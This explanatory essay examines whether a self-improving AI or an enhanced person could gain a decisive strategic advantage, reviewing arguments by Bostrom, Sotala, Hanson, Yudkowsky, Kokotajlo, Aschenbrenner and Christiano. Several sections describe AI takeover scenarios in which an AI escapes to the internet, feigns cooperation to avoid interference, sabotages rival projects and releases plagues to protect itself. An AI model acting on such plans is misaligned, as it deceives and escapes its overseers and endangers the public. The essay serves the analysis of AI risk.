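# Could an enhanced person or a self-improving AI gain decisive power, and how much do motives matter?

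## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how motives enter the question

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. Some writers on AI risk fear that a self-improving AI could gain such an advantage and act on its own goals. Others think that a government, a company or a single person could gain one by controlling an AI, or that a person could gain one by radically enhancing their own mind. The danger depends partly on how likely such a lead is and partly on what its holder wants.

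Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage, on page 78 of the book, as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would allow the holder "to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is always relative to what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. According to the same entry, domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, because a ruler of the world may have to be safe from any attack that others could mount now or later.

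Being far stronger than an opponent is not enough for a decisive advantage either. In a critique of the AI race between the United States and China, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was by every measure the stronger side in all three but, on Mateusz's reading, failed each time to get the government it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met attempts at contact with violence. An industrial state could easily kill the islanders, but Mateusz doubts that it could impose its will on them at an "acceptable moral cost". The comparison is loose because, as Mateusz concedes, outsiders have little to gain from the island. Still, it illustrates that a conqueror without scruples needs a smaller advantage than one who wants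 to spare lives, which Bostrom's definition does not address.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world, so the researcher Kaj Sotala introduced a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, in a 2018 book chapter. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* defines it as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that wiped out most of humanity and perished in the same attack would have held a major advantage but not a decisive one. Reaching the lower threshold does not require a superhuman mind, since Sotala notes that whoever controls the arsenal of a nuclear power could start a third world war. He also gives a reason why an AI might strike before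 it was sure of winning. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so an early attempt with poor odds may be the best one available.

If someone did take control of the world, the result might be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise stayed in the background. It could even be a moral code, if enough people followed and enforced it to coordinate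 the behaviour of the whole world. Some singletons could arise by agreement, without anyone holding a decisive advantage, and someone who did hold such an advantage might choose not to form a singleton.

Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states may be unable to solve. A bad one would be free of the checks that now limit bad government, which are emigration, invasion by other states, and the risk that a stagnant country falls behind its competitors. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, it might also last forever.

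### Superintelligence, takeoff and intelligence explosion

Most accounts of how someone could gain such an advantage begin with superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that a chess program does not qualify because it surpasses people in only one narrow field. A person could qualify if technology raised their intelligence far enough. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is in practice beyond humans, much as human reasoning is beyond other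 animals. An AI could be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's definition if it had the abilities that a takeover requires, and Sotala looks in particular at social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observes that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because they might be working for many different owners.

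Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years or longer, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes Bostrom as counting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. So two people may expect takeoff to last the same number of months but disagree about whether that is fast. The duration limits what rivals and governments have time to do and determines how much a lead matters. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the front-runner's present capability. Two laboratories six months apart could be nearly equal in a slow takeoff but very unequal in a fast one.

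An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists "recursive self-improvement" and "automated AI R&D" among the current terms for the stage at which AI systems do most or all AI research.

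A tool can help its makers without setting off an intelligence explosion. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes internet searches ten per cent faster, and its employees spend about half a per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This feedback loop becomes powerful only after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when a system's own work starts to contribute more to its further improvement than outsiders' work does. An intelligence explosion could drive a takeoff, but human researchers could also bring about a takeoff more gradually through ordinary work on better AI.

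### Who might hold the advantage

Writers on the subject discuss five kinds of actor that might gain decisive power: an AI acting for itself, one person, a small group, a company and a state. Experts disagree partly over which of them to expect. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" is the view that humans will lose control and the power will pass to the AI. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work that humans do now, but do not expect it to give any one actor the military means to defeat all the others.

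In the scenario that Sotala calls the classic takeover, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself, escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret and then strikes. In another of his scenarios, Google lets an AI adviser guide its strategy, grows more powerful by following the advice, and becomes too strong for society to stop, while code that the AI has written quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google formally holds the decisive advantage, but the adviser may hold it in practice if no one at the company dares to overrule it.

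States are the usual candidates in writing on the AI race, and Mateusz's critique deals only with them. A single person could also hold the advantage, by commanding an AI or by being enhanced. Bostrom described an example of such enhancement in 2002, the "transcending upload", which is a human mind copied into a computer and then made superintelligent.

A decisive strategic advantage may go to someone other than the group that did the work. Grace distinguishes the people who build an AI, the people who control the project, and the people the finished AI acts for, who may be its customers. In the discussion under her post, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities while it alone had the atomic bomb. A second reader doubted this, given what the Soviet Union had survived in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the suggestion plausible,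 but pointed out that a small group inside the American effort would have found it very hard to take over the world for itself. When a state's advantage depends on the cooperation of thousands of people, no particular one of them holds it.

### From a lead to a bad outcome

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom's chapter on the subject is mainly about whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage and, if so, whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. To estimate the danger, we need to divide the problem further, into four steps.

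1. Someone gains a lead over all others in a capability that matters, such as AI research.
2. The holder turns the lead into power, for instance through weapons, money or influence over people, until nobody can resist effectively.
3. The holder uses that power to take control, when it would have been possible to sell the technology, share it or leave the world as it was.
4. The result is bad for everyone else.

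For any one candidate, the chance of a bad outcome by this route is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(bad outcome) = P(lead) × P(power, given the lead) × P(use, given the power) × P(bad result, given the use)

If each of the four steps had even odds, the product would be one in sixteen, though this is an illustration and not an estimate. Someone who is confident about three of the steps can still think the danger small because they doubt the other. But the product covers only one candidate, and there are several. Similarly, Sotala calls his scenarios disjunctive because they are alternative routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Some of those routes also stop short of world domination, so a low estimate for the whole chain does not rule out a disaster at the level of a major strategic advantage.

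Motives could most directly affect whether the holder uses the power and how bad the result is. They could also affect the earlier steps, though less directly, because they influence who seeks a lead and what means that person or system will use.

### Four kinds of motive

The relevant motives are malice, selfishness, indifference and good will, which differ mainly in how much weight the holder gives to the welfare of others.

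A malicious holder gives other people's welfare negative weight and wants them to suffer or die. Sotala lists terrorism among the reasons someone might deliberately set an AI free, and a terrorist who did so to kill people would be acting from malice. The related term "malevolent actor" is somewhat wider, covering people with marked psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, many of whom would hurt others for gain without enjoying the harm.

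A selfish holder of decisive power is willing to let other people lose out for its own gain. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the possibility that the creators of a superintelligence build it to serve only themselves and not humanity in general. They may wish the rest of the world no harm, and might even be generous once they had everything they wanted.

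Indifference gives the welfare of others no weight. It is the motive writers most often attribute to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, an AI whose only goal is to raise a factory's output might cover the world's farmland with more factories. People would starve because the AI had a use for the land, even though it never aimed to harm them. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

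A holder of decisive power who has good will wants other people to fare well. For example, Amadori and colleagues describe some supporters of the dominance doctrine who hope that a coalition of democracies will win the race and then use its position to press other countries into a non-proliferation regime and perhaps to promote democratic reform. The countries under pressure might describe the same policy differently. A holder can have good will and still misjudge what is good for others.

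When an AI holds the advantage and acts for itself, only its own motives count, whatever its makers intended. Well-meaning programmers could build an indifferent AI by mistake, and a malicious ruler could own an AI whose only aim is to obey. Human motives may also change. Mateusz warns that power might corrupt the values of a small ruling class that controlled such an AI, even if that class had entered the race to protect democracy.

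## The case that a self-improving AI could gain one

An AI might get far enough ahead to take over the world by improving itself so quickly that its rivals had no time to respond. Or it might need only a modest edge in one kind of attack, without being much cleverer than people in general. Progress might also speed up so much everywhere that a lead of a few months would matter as much as a lead of decades used to.

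### A sudden leap in intelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how fast a system would get smarter with a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Grace points out in *Superintelligence 6* that the equation is true by definition. The argument for a leap therefore depends on Bostrom's reasons for thinking that optimization power will rise and recalcitrance will hold steady or fall once AI reaches human level.

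Bostrom thinks that a human-level AI might be easy to improve because it could quickly read everything on the internet, and because its owners could buy it far more hardware. AI might also improve suddenly if programmers were missing only one key insight and then found it, or if a system changed methods. If a system can solve problems in two ways and always uses the better one, nobody may notice that the worse method is improving quickly until it overtakes the other. From then on, the whole system improves at the faster rate. Bostrom also suspects that people exaggerate the distance from a stupid machine to a brilliant one. In an illustration he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to us but are close together on a scale that includes other animals.

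Grace doubts that cheap hardware and unread text would still be available to a human-level AI, because developers would probably have used both to reach human level. Companies now train language models on much of the internet's text from the start, which supports her objection. Each gain could also happen only once. She concludes that the case for a leap must rest mainly on a huge increase in optimization power.

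Some of this increase would come from people, since an AI near human level would attract interest and investment. The rest would come from the AI itself, once it was good enough at AI research to contribute to its own improvement. Suppose that people supply a constant effort E and that the AI adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, I. If a is the effort that each unit of intelligence supplies and R is recalcitrance, then:

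dI/dt = (E + aI) / R

At first E is much larger than aI, so intelligence grows at a steady pace. Bostrom's crossover comes when aI equals E. If R stays constant, growth then becomes nearly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.7R/a. If R falls as the AI improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if R rises in proportion to I, growth returns to a steady pace, however much of the work the AI does. An AI that does its own research will therefore set off an explosion only if further improvements do not become harder too quickly.

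Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one. Grace finds the approach to crossover the most doubtful part of the argument. Many technologies attract more investment without any single project coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful ideas, and Bostrom does not estimate how much effort would be enough. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems are already speeding up its development work, but that none can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

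An AI could also gain from running faster, without being any cleverer. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes a "speed explosion" in which an AI designs faster hardware, moves onto it, and needs less time to design the next generation. If the first redesign took two years and each new generation ran twice as fast, the following redesigns would take one year, six months, three months and so on, until physical limits stopped the series in less than four years. This would work only if machines did most of the manufacturing, because a factory that depends on people does not speed up when the AI does. Sotala also considers a "hardware overhang", in which computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone knows how to program it. Whoever found the right algorithm could then run thousands or millions of AIs at once.

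### Yudkowsky's argument for recursion

Yudkowsky had defended the idea of a leap in late 2008, in a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, in which "foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. The company keeps its best improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone should find it more believable for an AI.

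The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team first showed the public the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. He uses "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes how the competitor is built. Better software helped Engelbart's researchers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the thing that does the designing. Yudkowsky therefore considers the rise of the human brain, which gave one species power over all the others, a better precedent than any company. Competitors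 can usually copy a good design, but he also mentions that an early lead might become exclusive if an AI seized the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defended them against other AIs.

Yudkowsky also argues that a smooth, gradual rise would be a coincidence, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. When improvements feed back into the ability to improve, he expects them either to peter out or to set off ever larger ones. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to slightly fewer than one more. In Enrico Fermi's first pile, an average of 1.0006 was enough to double the reaction every two minutes.

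The equation above suggests that the choice is less stark, because growth can continue indefinitely without exploding if recalcitrance rises along with intelligence. This holds for a wide range of rates at which recalcitrance might rise, so the argument from coincidence is weaker than it looks. A leap remains possible if recalcitrance stays flat. Hanson's main reply was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a big community of builders and users.

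### What a six-month lead would be worth

Even a very fast takeoff would give no one a decisive advantage if several projects went through it together, but Bostrom expects that they would not. In KatjaGrace's summary, he finds that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a typical lead will finish before its closest rival begins. If it lasts months, the result could go either way, and if it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance side by side. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI or several would end up in control, argues more generally that one AI is likely to dominate if the first AI to seek power gains it quickly compared with the time before the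 next one appears.

A rival that has already started its own takeoff may still be far behind. Suppose that two projects follow the same exponential path, with the follower L weeks behind, and that capability doubles every D weeks. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then:

Ratio = 2^(L/D)

For a lead of 26 weeks, the ratio depends on the doubling time as follows.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 26 weeks | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
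|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 0.5 | about 1.4 times |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 2 times |
| 13 weeks | 2 | 4 times |
| 4 weeks | 6.5 | about 90 times |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The two-week doubling time has some basis in Hanson's estimates of past economic growth, which Bostrom reports. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and about 140 times faster with the move to industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, and it describes the whole economy, not the capability of a single AI.

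It is hard to say what being 8,000 times as capable would mean, because intelligence has no agreed scale. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asks how to rate a computer whose much greater processing power only lets it forecast the weather a few more days ahead. Its intelligence might have risen many times over or only by a small fixed amount.

The ratio also does not show how long the leader could keep its advantage. In every row of the table, the follower reaches the leader's present level after 26 weeks, so the leader has half a year to turn its capability into something that will protect it later. A plan that requires building factories might take longer. The largest figure requires thirteen doublings in a row. If the AI reached a limit after five, it could never be more than 32 times as capable as a follower at the starting level, and the follower would soon catch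 up.

### The superpowers and the takeover

Bostrom links intelligence to power through six "cognitive superpowers". A system has one if it greatly outperforms humanity at a strategically important task.

- Intelligence amplification is skill at AI research, which lets the system make itself smarter.
- Strategizing is skill at planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation is skill at persuading people, for instance to let the AI out of confinement or to change a government's policy.
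- Hacking lets the AI take over computers, steal money and seize control of infrastructure.
- Technology research could give it new weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity earns it money to spend on influence, services and equipment.

In Bostrom's account, an AI could start with just one of the six abilities, intelligence amplification, because a system that can make itself smarter can develop the others. Readers in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggest that some of the others might work just as well as a starting point. An extremely persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking or business could raise the money for the work.

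Bostrom's example of a takeover is much like Sotala's classic takeover and has four phases. In the first, programmers build a "seed AI", which can improve itself to some extent but still needs their help. In the second, it becomes better than they are at AI design and acquires the remaining superpowers. In the third, it secretly makes a long-term plan and may pretend to be cooperative so that nobody interferes. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it might persuade them to connect it or find a technical way out. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. It might attack people directly with weapons it has invented, or ignore them and destroy their habitat while building factories and power plants.

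Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's to show how an AI with no body might start acting in the physical world. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays someone to mix the products, or tricks them into doing it. The products assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Each step before the last uses a service people already sell or a favour someone might do for money. The scenario also requires the AI to get the design right with very little trial and error. Bostrom intends it as an illustration, and he expects a real superintelligence would find a better plan than any people can think of.

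### An edge in one field

An AI might not have to be far ahead in everything. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but is not necessary, because the AI only needs an offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. In his main example, the AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to defeat all countermeasures but is only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that ruin human society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy abandoned facilities.

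A small edge could be enough, because attack may be easier than defence. Sotala takes this point from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers adopt new technology sooner than the institutions that have to stop them. Attackers also need to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attempt. A single plague can cost millions of dollars to contain, and the attacker can release a new variant as soon as a vaccine is ready. If attack is easier, an AI could still have the edge it needed even if diminishing returns stopped its self-improvement a little above human level.

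But Schneier also says that society has mostly won so far, because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. He leaves open whether this will remain true as technology advances. If the survivors could still shut the AI down, even a very deadly plague would give it only a major strategic advantage.

The AI would also have to survive its own attack. If it destroyed civilization while it still depended on power stations run by people, it would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore need some ability to rebuild. This is the most demanding part of Sotala's scenario, because running power plants and making computer chips take many skills. The mathematician Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's essay, adds that the requirement will become easier to meet as people automate more of their infrastructure. Whether the AI can aim its attack also matters. States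 have generally avoided engineered plagues because the disease could spread back to their own people, but that risk would not deter an AI with no biological parts. Attacking the wider economy would be riskier, since the AI might rely on it for supplies.

An AI with good prospects would have reason to wait to attack until it could look after itself. But if it expected people to destroy it soon, it might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild. Like a human conqueror, it would need less capability to gain power if it were willing to kill.

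Sotala also describes a slower route that requires no attack at first. Companies have a strong incentive to replace workers with AI that does the same job for less money. As AI systems became more flexible, people might hand them more and more tasks, until the systems ran large parts of society. An AI that gained power this way might later find a way to make itself even more powerful.

### How a gradual takeoff might still produce a winner

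Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain decisive power even in a gradual takeoff. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff think instead that rival projects would keep one another in check. He assumed, borrowing a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he put the chance that some project or AI would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to, at 30 per cent or more.

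Kokotajlo's evidence was the history of warfare since the Industrial Revolution. He compared states using the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years before. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those steamships obsolete. In a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, only a lack of ammunition would stop the newer ones. Kokotajlo concluded that a great power with a thirty-year lead could have conquered everyone else. If change runs 10 times faster, the equivalent lead is three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, the lead is less than four months.

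Military power depends on much more than the quality of weapons, as one of Kokotajlo's own examples shows. He imagined moving all of Germany from 1939 back to 1910 and judged that it would be about 400 points stronger than the world it found there. But Germany in 1939 imported fuel and other materials, and its reserves were too small for a long war. It might have tried to seize supplies in western Europe, but the industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so its tanks might have run out of petrol. An AI project decades ahead in research could face a similar difficulty if its inventions needed parts that no one yet made.

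Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world was making more discoveries. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each of its ideas. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most ideas, even if it produced only a small part of the total.

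Spying or the need for money could force a project to give up its secrets. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks would increase, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. On money, he noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so investors might support a secretive project for long enough. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak much less than an entire economy.

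In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead. Spying and sales then reduce its lead to six months. He equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if change is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, six months would be enough only if change were at least 60 times faster.

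### The mistake Kokotajlo found

A few months after writing the essay, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious problem, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 new ideas a year. The rival needs three years to catch up. If research speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, it can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

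Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind provided 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration and pushed the second car just as hard. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

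The same correction applies to the six-month lead. The figure of 8,000 assumes the leader stays 26 weeks ahead while the doubling time falls from a year to two weeks. If the lead shrinks in the same proportion, from 26 weeks to one, the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable as the follower. So the outcome depends heavily on how much of the progress happens in secret inside the leading project.

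Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong, but he still partly accepted its conclusion. He continued to believe that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a takeoff of this kind, and that such leads are reasonably common in technology. He no longer believed that a project could easily maintain such a lead, though he thought one might if research were concentrated enough. He guessed that a company making 30 per cent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably succeed.

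He also pointed out that a company might use lobbying and activism, with the help of its technology, to gain control of the United States government without having to defeat the country in a war. By then, the AIs the company had built or bought would have taken control of it. In the discussion that followed, he said that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because AI might improve faster than secrets leaked.

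### A lead of months between states

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a much stronger claim about states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, a century of military progress might take less than a decade.

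Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The calculation resembles Kokotajlo's, since two or three years at ten times the normal pace of progress equal 20 or 30 ordinary years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

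The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles quickly, but the coalition was only trying to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and did not have to govern Iraq afterwards. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear arsenal, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He offers no test or detailed analysis of these systems, and an attacker would need nearly all of them to work the first time, since a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities.

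He goes further and suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Three months at ten times the normal pace would be worth only two and a half years of progress, so this claim rests on Aschenbrenner's argument that a few months could separate an AI of roughly human ability from one that is far superior. Before it had time to build a new army, the state with the better AI might disable its rival's forces by hacking or threaten its rival's leaders with drones. This is the sudden leap again, with a government in control of the AI, and it is no more likely than the rapid explosion it depends on.

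The state would also have to keep its AI to itself. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished copy of an automated AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion.

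## The case that rivals would prevent it

Rivals could prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage by keeping up with the front-runner or by holding it back. They could keep up by making the same discoveries themselves, or by buying, copying or stealing them. A frightened state could hold the front-runner back by sabotaging or bombing its computers. A front-runner that expected this would try to keep its work secret and its computers secure.

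### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson replied to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, soon after the book came out. He agrees that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that the economy may then grow much faster. But he finds a "local explosion" implausible. In this scenario, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat at first, and within weeks it is strong enough to take over the world.

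To Hanson, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind achieves by having many well-made parts, or "modules." A machine that innovated much better than everyone else in every field would need much better versions of thousands of modules. He thinks this is far beyond what a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He draws an analogy to industry, which needed thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging it alone and using it to threaten the town.

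Trade makes it even harder to pull ahead. A team that improves some software usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the improvement. Bostrom measures his imaginary project against a fixed benchmark, the abilities of present-day humanity, but Hanson expects the rest of the world to improve as well. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but a project gains on the world only if this feedback is stronger inside the project than outside. The project could keep its improvements secret, but it would then lose revenue it needs to grow.

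A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on this difference. Suppose a project starts with a share s of the world's capacity to innovate and doubles its capacity every d weeks, while everyone else together doubles theirs every D weeks. The project matches the rest of the world after t weeks, where:

t = log₂((1 − s)/s) / (1/d − 1/D)

A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity and doubles it every 4 weeks catches up with the rest of the world in about 43 weeks if the rest of the world takes a year to double. It needs nearly four years if the rest of the world doubles every 5 weeks, and it never catches up if everyone doubles at the same speed.

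Hanson's view of AI has held up less well than his point about trade. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how deep learning has since performed steadily better with more data and computing power. This one general method has improved many abilities at once, without anyone building thousands of modules by hand.

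But the method is expensive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put the cost of the hardware needed for frontier AI at billions of dollars, so a small team is unlikely to take the world by surprise. A giant company that started with a tenth of the world's capacity would have to outgrow everyone else by a factor of only nine, whereas Hanson's tiny project would need a factor of about a thousand.

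In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still maintains that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones and that intelligence should be no different. He also responds to Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, the rise of the human brain. He reads the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than from a clearly different design. Yudkowsky could reply that a few modest improvements were then enough to produce language and culture.

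In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that a sudden takeover by one AI would require a technology with three rare traits: it advances in a large jump, it improves abilities across the board, and it is powerful yet kept secret by a single project for long. He puts the probability of his takeover scenario at much less than one per cent. However, the scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so this is not his estimate for a decisive lead alone.

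Much of the disagreement is about how much secrecy to expect. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky said that competitors' results become more unequal when winning once helps a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Results become more equal when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when firms need inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Hanson observes that gains were spread much more evenly in the farming and industrial revolutions than in the early history of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. He attributes the difference mainly to leakier information and expects leaks to continue. Yudkowsky adds that competitors share less when they think they are racing to be first to a single great prize. If he is right, companies that came to believe a decisive advantage was possible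 would become more secretive just when leaks mattered most.

### Weaker AI would come first

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argued that before anyone builds an AI capable of transforming the world overnight, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and before that, one that is slightly worse again. Each would be valuable enough for companies, armies and governments to use. By the time the most powerful AI arrived, weaker ones would already have transformed the economy, and the front-runner would face rivals with AI nearly as good as its own. The same argument applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at AI research should come before one that is excellent at it.

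Christiano also proposed a test, by which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When Hanson wrote his reply to Bostrom, the economy took about fifteen years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than anything in history. That speed does not undermine Christiano's argument, provided that everyone speeds up together.

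Christiano's argument does not require intelligence to consist of thousands of modules, so the success of deep learning counts less against it than against Hanson's. But it does require people to adopt each new AI about as fast as researchers improve it. If research ran far ahead of adoption, armies and factories might still be using much older systems when the front-runner's best one appeared. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics think even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. These delays would hold up the front-runner's weapons too, but its rivals would be slow to gain the protection Christiano expects.

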